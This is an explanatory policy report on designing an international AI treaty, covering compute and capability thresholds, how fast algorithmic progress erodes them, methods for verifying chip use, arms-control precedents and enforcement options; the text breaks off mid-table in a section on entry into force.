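If the British and Canadian institutes disagreed about a model, an agreement could settle the matter only if both governments had already accepted a common threshold. The easiest threshold to agree on is an amount of training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) discusses compute as a way for lawmakers to pick out the models that need attention. But a treaty is meant to prevent harm, and the connection between compute and harm is loose and changes every year.

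### What each kind of threshold measures

Compute can stand in for danger because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. The evidence linking compute to capability is a set of "scaling laws", which critics cited in Scholefield and colleagues' review describe as patterns in past experiments, not laws of nature. In a post explaining its own thresholds, MIRI adds that these laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text rather than what it can do. The predictions also depend on training methods and data staying the same, but both are improving fast.

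A compute threshold can therefore be wrong in either direction. A very large run might produce a harmless weather model, while a smaller one with better data might produce a model skilled at hacking. MIRI still prefers a compute threshold because by the time anyone can test a model's abilities, it may be too late to contain it. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and that a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble that 10²⁴ isn't enough. One reader of the post thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, in which case no compute threshold would help, because a single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day.

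Capability is closer to the danger, but the result depends on the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. In their formula, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test used as the reference point, has an α of 1 and a difficulty D of 0. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula gives them scores of 83 and 93 per cent. On a hypothetical harder test with an α of 2 and a D of 3, they would score 6 and 33 per cent. A pass mark of 20 per cent would separate the two models on the harder test but not on WinoGrande, where both would pass. Negotiators would have to agree on the test as well as the pass mark, and replace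 the test once models scored too high for it to separate them.

A general score also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding test than the formula predicts and worse on one that involves images, so a model with an ordinary score could still be unusually good at something dangerous. Tests for particular dangers avoid this problem, but Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the prompts can change the results significantly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

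Companies have already reached some of their own capability thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was "Critical", the highest level in its policy, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The threshold affected how OpenAI released the model, but it came too late to affect whether OpenAI trained it.

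In principle, a threshold should be based on risk, since the same model may be dangerous or fairly harmless depending on its safeguards and who can use it. But risk is hard to measure. Suppose a treaty prohibited any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a million deaths. From the same test results, one expert could estimate the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

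### The lines in current proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four of them state figures, which are in FLOP for training and FLOP/s for hardware:

| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict line for training | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Strict line for further training | – | 10²³ | – | – |
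| Regulated from | – | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Strict line for hardware speed | – | – | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Hardware regulated from | – | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

An activity is prohibited above a "strict" threshold and needs a licence or monitoring above a "regulated" one. Across the proposals, the strict and regulated thresholds for training each vary by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs at a tenth of the size at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would start to regulate them.

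Most of these entries match the proposals, but the first column is doubtful. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". They propose halting training above a critical threshold, but don't set that threshold at 10²⁵ in that discussion. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the table may reflect what his group had in mind.

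Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for reporting compute to a regulator, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates. His upper limits are adjustable and cover the computation used to run a model as well as to train it. According to a ControlAI briefing, *A Narrow Path* uses the same figure for its training licence.

Published estimates of training compute show how much the choice of line matters:

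| Model | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10²⁴ | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | 0.4 times | 0.004 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | 0.5 times | 0.005 times |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | 2 times | 0.02 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 50 times | 0.5 times |

The first two estimates come from Scher and colleagues' paper, and the others from Epoch AI. The lowest strict threshold would have stopped all four models, and the highest would have stopped none. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so at the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ would cost about a billion. Universities and small companies could run into a limit of 10²⁴, but only a few of the richest developers could reach 10²⁷.

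These differences partly reflect when people wrote and what they thought governments would accept. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control*, which they described as about the size of ChatGPT. Miotti was also lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which starts its ban a thousand times higher, though nothing suggests that large models became a thousand times safer in between. A reader of MIRI's post suspected that political feasibility shaped the thresholds in existing laws more than safety analysis did, and the same may be true of some of the proposals.

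### How fast a compute line ages

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, but some newer estimates are higher. If it falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in

t = log 10 / log g

years. When g is 3, a result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need only 10²⁴ in about 2.1 years. The same method shows how long it would take for a model as good as Grok 4 to fit under the lowest strict line:

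| Yearly gain (g) | Tenfold fall | From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.5 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found the same central figure. Both estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 95 per cent intervals of 1.5 to 64 for the first and 2 to 40 for the second.

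Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold. They assume that capability depends on training compute, F, and on the quality of a model's methods and data, b:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given C fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

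The result is very sensitive to k. The gain is a factor of 4 per year with the value from Llama 2 alone, and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues instead followed only the models with the best methods at each date, they got a factor of 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40.

The sixtyfold rate comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far. He then averaged the slopes, weighting the levels by his own judgment, and got 60. The median slope was only 16. He expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, so 60 is better treated as a bad case than as a forecast.

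The Epoch AI essay, whose author contributed to some of these studies, guesses that the rate of progress is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It warns that this guess might change for arbitrary reasons. The rate is uncertain partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, and partly because they may tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

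Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher measures how quickly developers can match what others have already achieved, partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out. Distillation makes it easier to copy an ability but doesn't produce a model more capable than the one being copied. A threshold meant to keep an existing ability from spreading, such as help with biological weapons, therefore probably goes out of date at Scher's faster rate, while one meant to prevent something nobody has built yet should last longer.

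A threshold that seems very cautious when the drafters choose it might not be cautious at all by the time enough states have ratified the agreement. MIRI's post assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. After two years of threefold annual gains, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what previously took 9 × 10²⁴. With twentyfold annual gains, the same run would match an earlier one of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly as large as Grok 4's training run.

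All these rates come from years without a cap, and a cap might slow the improvements that undermine it. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If developers can't do large runs, they may find fewer such advances.

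This evidence is suggestive, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times below the lowest strict threshold. Better data also seems to explain much of the recent progress, and collecting it may not require large runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 for leading models as a group. On the central estimate, a fixed compute cap with no limit on research would slow progress by a little less than half.

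### Computation after the main training run

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that individual techniques for doing so are usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It cites another that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of a roughly tenfold increase. A developer could therefore keep the main run just under a compute threshold and still end up with a model that would once have needed a run well above it.

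One answer is to add up the computation used to produce a model. In the appendices to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts the original training, any later fine-tuning and data preparation. For a distilled model, he also counts the training of the larger model. If a company used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the output of one the size of Grok 4, the total would be 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the small model would count as a large one. This closes the distillation loophole but leaves another, because computation used in discarded attempts doesn't count.

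The compute used to run a model is harder to deal with. A model often gives better answers if it can reason for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, but a training threshold doesn't count the compute used for either. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include it.

Aguirre would also limit the computation used to run models, with caps of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on speed and 10²⁷ FLOP on the total that goes into any output. About 100,000 H100s at peak speed would reach the first limit, and they would reach the second after 116 days. A regulator would then need reliable records of how companies use their models, which is much more to check than a list of training runs. But if running models for longer becomes the main way to improve them, a rule about training alone will miss much of the danger. Scher and colleagues say they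 see early signs of this shift and that their agreement would work less well if governments delayed it.

### Combining compute with tests

The European Union's AI Act already sets a legal compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the rule is more flexible than a single figure suggests. The total includes later training and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the company can try to rebut this by showing that the model has unusual features that make it safe. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, suggests that it is just as risky.

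That second power matters because the threshold alone would miss some strong models. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to catch up within months with OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of its day, but its estimated training compute was less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP. Without the power to designate models, regulators would have had to treat R1 as low-risk because its developer used compute efficiently.

An international agreement could go further and, like the conditional treaty, use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens to those models. Scholefield and colleagues call compute an "initial filter", and their treaty would let the safety institutes add other measures. A threshold can be fairly crude if crossing it only triggers testing, because wrongly flagging a harmless model then leads to an unnecessary test rather than a ban on a useful model.

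Suppose the parties required tests for runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP and banned runs above 10²⁷. A run the size of Grok 4's would fall between the two, so it could continue as long as the tests found nothing beyond the agreed limits. The ban would still be needed because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Testers would also need to sample models below 10²⁵ to find out whether the testing threshold had become too high.

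Test results can also help decide when to move the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. For example, if the record for that level fell from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties would divide the threshold by five. The parties would only have to measure general progress, not identify every dangerous ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues still want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

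The margin needed depends on how often the threshold is revised. With a sixfold yearly gain and an annual review, the threshold is six times too high by the end of the year. With a review every two months, it gets only about 35 per cent too high. Even with a sixtyfold yearly gain, it would be about double what it should be after two months. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, argue that revisions may be needed as often as every couple of months. An annual conference of governments couldn't revise the threshold that often, and a procedure that required every party to ratify each change would be even slower.

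Most designs therefore let a smaller body revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would leave it to the safety institutes, and Al Ramiah and colleagues to an expert panel. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. Experts can act faster than governments, but lowering the threshold may shut down a project worth billions of dollars, and the government concerned will want a say.

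The voting rule matters here as it does for approving a model. If lowering the threshold required a unanimous vote, the most optimistic institute could block the change. A majority vote would prevent that, but the United States and China might not accept being outvoted.

The treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically unless the parties vote to stop it, so that a deadlock would not leave an outdated threshold in place. It would have to specify a rate, and the estimates vary too widely for anyone to be confident in one. The parties could correct the rate as evidence came in, but only slowly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months when every model sped up, but it also gave false alarms 38 per cent of the time on average when nothing had changed. That is accurate enough to justify calling a meeting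 of the parties, but not changing a legal limit.

A threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover ordinary computing. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP as the point where monitoring begins partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by a factor of six each year would reach 10²² in less than four years. Long before that, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, many more people would be able to break the rules, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

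## Whether compliance can be checked and enforced

How small a group of chips inspectors must be able to find depends on the training limit. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored data centres. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach the point where monitoring starts and the point where the ban starts, they would need

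10²² / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or five years

Scher and colleagues' own figures of a week and two years assume that the developer uses less precise numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast, and gets slightly more work out of each chip. On either estimate, somebody with 16 chips could secretly do a run that the treaty requires them to report, but would need a lot of patience to do a banned one. With more chips, the wait shortens quickly:

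| H100-class chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years | A few servers in a room |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites |
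| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Draws about 100 megawatts |

The times assume that the chips work together perfectly. The descriptions of the larger sites draw on Koopmanschap and Barten and assume that nobody is trying to hide those sites.

To enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold in current proposals, inspectors would mostly have to find sites with tens of thousands of chips, which they can probably do. If the threshold were 10²⁴, they would have to find sites with a few hundred chips, which is much harder. Stricter limits are therefore harder to check, but they become necessary as training methods improve.

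Small groups of chips might also share a training run. If a hundred groups of 16 chips could cooperate as efficiently as one data centre, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. Slow connections make this inefficient, but methods for spreading training across many sites are improving. Scher and colleagues would count groups as a single cluster if the connections between them were faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is much faster than an ordinary internet connection.

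### What is ready and what isn't

Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what large clusters are computing and whether anyone is continuing restricted research. MIRI's report on verification estimates how long each method would take to develop:

| Method | What it can show | Time needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns declared chips and where they are | Under 1 year | Commercial records |
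| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are present | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres |
| Joint checks at the gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | Permanent foreign presence |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | No visits, if the chips are secure |
| Limits on data links | That separate groups of chips aren't training together | Under 1 year | Control of network equipment, but no code |
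| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared training run is genuine | 1–5 years | Code, data and model weights |
| Secure processors beside the chips | What the chips are doing | 2–5 years | Modification of the hardware |
| Tracking specialists | Whether experts have joined a secret project | Under 1 year | Personal information |
| Satellite images | Construction of large sites | Under 1 year | None |

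MIRI rates re-running and secure processors as moderately feasible and the other methods as highly feasible, if governments are seriously committed. The estimates date from November 2024, but the most advanced methods may be no closer now. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five years.

Most of the ways governments could soon check compliance involve letting foreign inspectors into data centres, because physical access can make up for immature technology. Less intrusive methods mostly depend on hardware that nobody has built yet and that both sides would have to trust. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors.

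### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with chip production because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This tracking is one of the less intrusive checks because manufacturers would have to reveal their output and customers but not what the customers compute.

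Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could account for nearly all new chips, because building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible. The system would still need China's cooperation, since China has its own growing chip industry.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A cluster of a million chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, though anyone is very unlikely to have gathered that many missing chips in one place.

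Scher and colleagues would require governments to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and put it in a declared data centre. They argue that old chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips but could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

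The draft treaty's 120-day deadline applies even to clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, but the timetable in its appendix allows governments up to two years to find them. A government could therefore keep to the timetable and still break the treaty. A later deadline for small clusters would avoid false accusations, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide them.

At a declared site, inspectors can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips, but 500 are missing. If the inspectors check 60, the chance that they notice at least one missing chip is

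1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 16 chips are missing, the chance of detecting the loss falls to about 9 per cent. Because occasional sampling detects large thefts well but not small ones, both drafts also rely on cameras, seals and checks at the gates.

The draft treaty lets a country demand an inspection of a suspicious undeclared site in another country, which must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These challenge inspections are highly intrusive, because the site may be a military base or a company's most secret laboratory, so the draft allows no more than 20 a year in any one country. If a country had 2,000 buildings with enough electricity for a hundred or so H100s, checking them all would take a century, so inspectors would need good intelligence to choose the right ones.

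A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council votes against it. An AI treaty could copy this, though the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

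### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether their owner is training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside the computers, but these measurements alone don't reliably distinguish training from other work. MIRI suggests that inspectors first see the code for a few approved tasks and record the measurements those tasks produce. Inspectors would look at the code again only if later measurements looked different from the recorded ones.

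A more promising method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. When a model is only answering questions, separate groups of chips need to exchange little more than text. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each adjustment takes two bytes, and the link to the rest of the data centre carries one gigabit a second. Sending one set of adjustments would take about 27 minutes. Over a training run with 50,000 such steps, the transfers alone would take two and a half years, whereas the same link could carry tens of millions of words a second.

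Inspectors could set up these limits with existing network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. But the limits would slow legitimate work with images and video, and would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication.

An agreement could also require developers to keep detailed records of each training run, including saved copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the results matched. In principle, a computer could do this and report only whether the record was true. But it would still need the developer's code and model weights, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Both sides would have to be confident that the data centre doing the checking couldn't leak them, and neither side has such a data centre.

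Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large site's work. Ten thousand H100s can do about 10²⁵ useful operations (FLOP) in a month. If inspectors verified 95 per cent of this, the unexplained part would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount needed to break a ban at 10²⁴. Two months of unexplained work would be enough to break it. To rule out a hidden run of 10²² FLOP in one month, inspectors would have to verify 99.9 per cent. Even honest records won't always match the work the chips did, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. MIRI gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

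Secure hardware could eventually replace much of this. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to signals from known places. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A small trusted processor next to each AI chip could also record the chip's work or stop it from running without a current licence. The processor's sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

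MIRI thinks engineers could develop one version of the technology for verifying how chips are used in a year or two, and fit it to existing chips in about another year. But each government would worry that the other had built in a backdoor, and intelligence agencies have the money and skill to look for flaws. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep inspectors on site until the technology had matured and, as a last resort, switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Switching chips off is reliable, but it may also shut down legitimate services that run on them, such as a hospital's software.

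Some industries already have permanent inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. But those inspectors work for the country's own government. To reassure military and intelligence agencies, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. This is probably unavoidable, but it would give inspectors the least access to the sites that rival governments had most reason to suspect.

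All these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than at showing that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. The second task matters more as models become better at AI research, and MIRI doesn't think anyone knows how to do it reliably. Some options will also disappear if governments wait.

### People and intelligence agencies

If the treaty restricts research as well as training, inspectors also need to know what scientists are doing. Scher and colleagues propose learning this through interviews, job tracking and auditors. The number of people who could lead a frontier project is probably in the hundreds, so it would be noticeable if a few dozen disappeared from public life. Governments could begin this monitoring within a year, but it would intrude on the lives of people nobody suspects of anything. A scientist's own government could also sit in on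 the interview, which would protect the scientist from mistreatment but make honest answers much less likely.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that cameras would miss. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87 per cent with 200 people, but only 10 per cent with ten. Whistleblowers are therefore a good safeguard against a large secret data centre but a poor one against a few researchers with ordinary computers.

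The draft treaty would void secrecy agreements that stopped people from reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This protection could make a real difference, since whistleblowers can face long prison terms. Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison after revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986. Scher and colleagues considered payments for informants but left them out because governments might see them as bribing their citizens to defect.

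National intelligence agencies would supply much of the remaining evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough to power about 10,000 H100s) in a test set of satellite images, but none of the four smaller ones. This is a single study with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites are hard to identify because they look like ordinary buildings. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, but millions of other commercial customers each use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s.

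These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government seriously tried to hide chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. MIRI would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings.

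Countries can use satellites without anyone's permission, and the draft treaty would forbid members from interfering with them. But only a few countries have strong intelligence services, so a small member might have to rely on findings from the United States or China, both of which would have their own interests in the result.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

The closest match for chip monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of more than 700 nuclear sites with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its inspectors track a scarce input through declared facilities, as chip monitors would, and countries that accept inspection can keep using that input for peaceful purposes. The agency's work shows that continuous international monitoring of an industry is possible.

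Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for an AI treaty. Inspectors can detect traces of nuclear material with a swab, but a chip keeps no lasting physical trace of what it has computed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, about eight kilograms by its own standard. That amount stays the same, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls each year. Finally, the IAEA does most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover the two leading AI developers, the United States and China.

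The American and Soviet arms treaties are a better precedent for checking compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could watch the gates of a former missile factory in the other's country for 13 years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. The inspectors were looking for missiles, though, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden calculation.

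Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which ran until 1991 while they regularly visited the country's declared sites. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agreed to them. AI inspectors would need such powers from the beginning, because an accurate register of declared chips is no evidence that all chips have been declared.

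The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a large civilian industry, so it is a useful model for inspecting private companies without exposing their trade secrets. Members have declared 97 former chemical weapons factories, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Challenge inspections do little to enforce a treaty if governments are afraid to request them. The major powers also had little military use for chemical weapons by the time they gave them up, which isn't true of AI.

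AI research most resembles biology, where a small team can do dangerous work with common equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body. Its members spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The same objections could stop an AI treaty. The convention's history also suggests a treaty should protect informants, since Western governments learned the scale of the secret Soviet programme largely from a scientist who defected in 1989.

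Frontier AI is still easier to police than biology, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, while producing a pathogen requires no equipment on that scale. This advantage applies to large training runs but not to research on new methods. If a treaty restricted both, something like nuclear safeguards could cover the training runs, but the limits on research would be not much easier to enforce than limits on biology.

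### What happens to a violator

Inspectors can find a violation that nobody can stop. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding evidence about its plutonium. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The mildest penalty is to take away the benefits of membership. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders could not. Losing this access would matter to a country that imports its chips and uses them for ordinary business, but much less to China, which makes some of its own, or to the United States, whose companies design most of them.

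Suspending a country's political rights is weaker still. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote after inspectors found that its air force had used chemical weapons, and there is little sign that this changed the government's behaviour.

Restrictions on chips and the machines that make them would do more damage. Western countries coordinated controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Supporters can argue that few companies make the essential equipment, so replacing it would take years. Critics can cite chip smuggling and the risk that a country cut off from foreign chips will work harder to build its own industry. Because the controls began as part of a rivalry, they may also look like an attempt to hold China back, even if the treaty describes them differently.

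A ban on chip sales to a violator can't stop a training run in progress, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. Those chips typically last a few years, and 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The sanction could still slow a project that needs many more chips.

Chips with licences that expire would work faster, because the authorities could refuse to renew them. Scher and colleagues also mention remote shutdown, but few governments would want their hospitals and banks to depend on a foreign official's approval. The Council's consensus rule would protect its two members from this penalty as well. In practice, the main deterrent to either member cheating would be knowing that the other would start training again too.

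If these measures failed, members could refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every country. UN sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme. They didn't stop North Korea from building more weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The United States, China, Britain and France also have vetoes, so referral is a realistic threat only against countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one. Supporters argue that the Security Council offers the clearest legal authority for strong measures. A small country might reasonably object that the countries most capable of developing AI could veto sanctions against themselves while imposing them on others.

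The most contested proposal is the use of force. The draft treaty justifies sabotage and air strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers also accept action against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model isn't an attack in any ordinary sense, and its danger would have to be predicted. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 on similar grounds, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

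Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. Their draft also forbids members from using such attacks to seize territory or overthrow a government. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a limited strike on a data centre could be the lesser evil, but someone who doubts that premise will see the clause allowing such a strike as permission to start a war.

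Iraq's experience is a poor argument for enforcing inspections by bombing. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American and British strikes of December 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors had to leave before the bombing and didn't return for nearly four years. By 2003 the American and British governments were so sure that Iraq still had banned weapons that they invaded, and they were wrong. Evidence of a secret AI project might be even harder to interpret, since outsiders could have only unusual electricity use and some missing chips to go on.

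The threat of a strike would also deter some countries less than others. A strike on a weak country might succeed, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could lead to nuclear war, so neither government is likely to believe it would happen. The duty to gather chips in a few declared places makes every other country more vulnerable. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in making the chips easier to destroy, but a government that fears its neighbours may see the register of data centres as a list of targets and leave some of its chips off it.

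## Who has to join, and how the agreement takes effect

A register of data centres does little good if the countries with most of the chips don't join the agreement. The 27 member states of the European Union could reach the target of twenty by themselves. Their treaty would be binding and multilateral, and it would cover the French developer Mistral, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek could still train whatever their own governments allowed.

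The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications to enter into force, which it did in January 2021. More than seventy states have joined, but none of the nine that have nuclear weapons. Supporters hope the treaty will make these weapons less acceptable, but so far it hasn't removed any warheads.

### Rules for entry into force

Negotiators can avoid this outcome by requiring more than a number of ratifications. Older treaties show the main options:

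| Rule | Treaty | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
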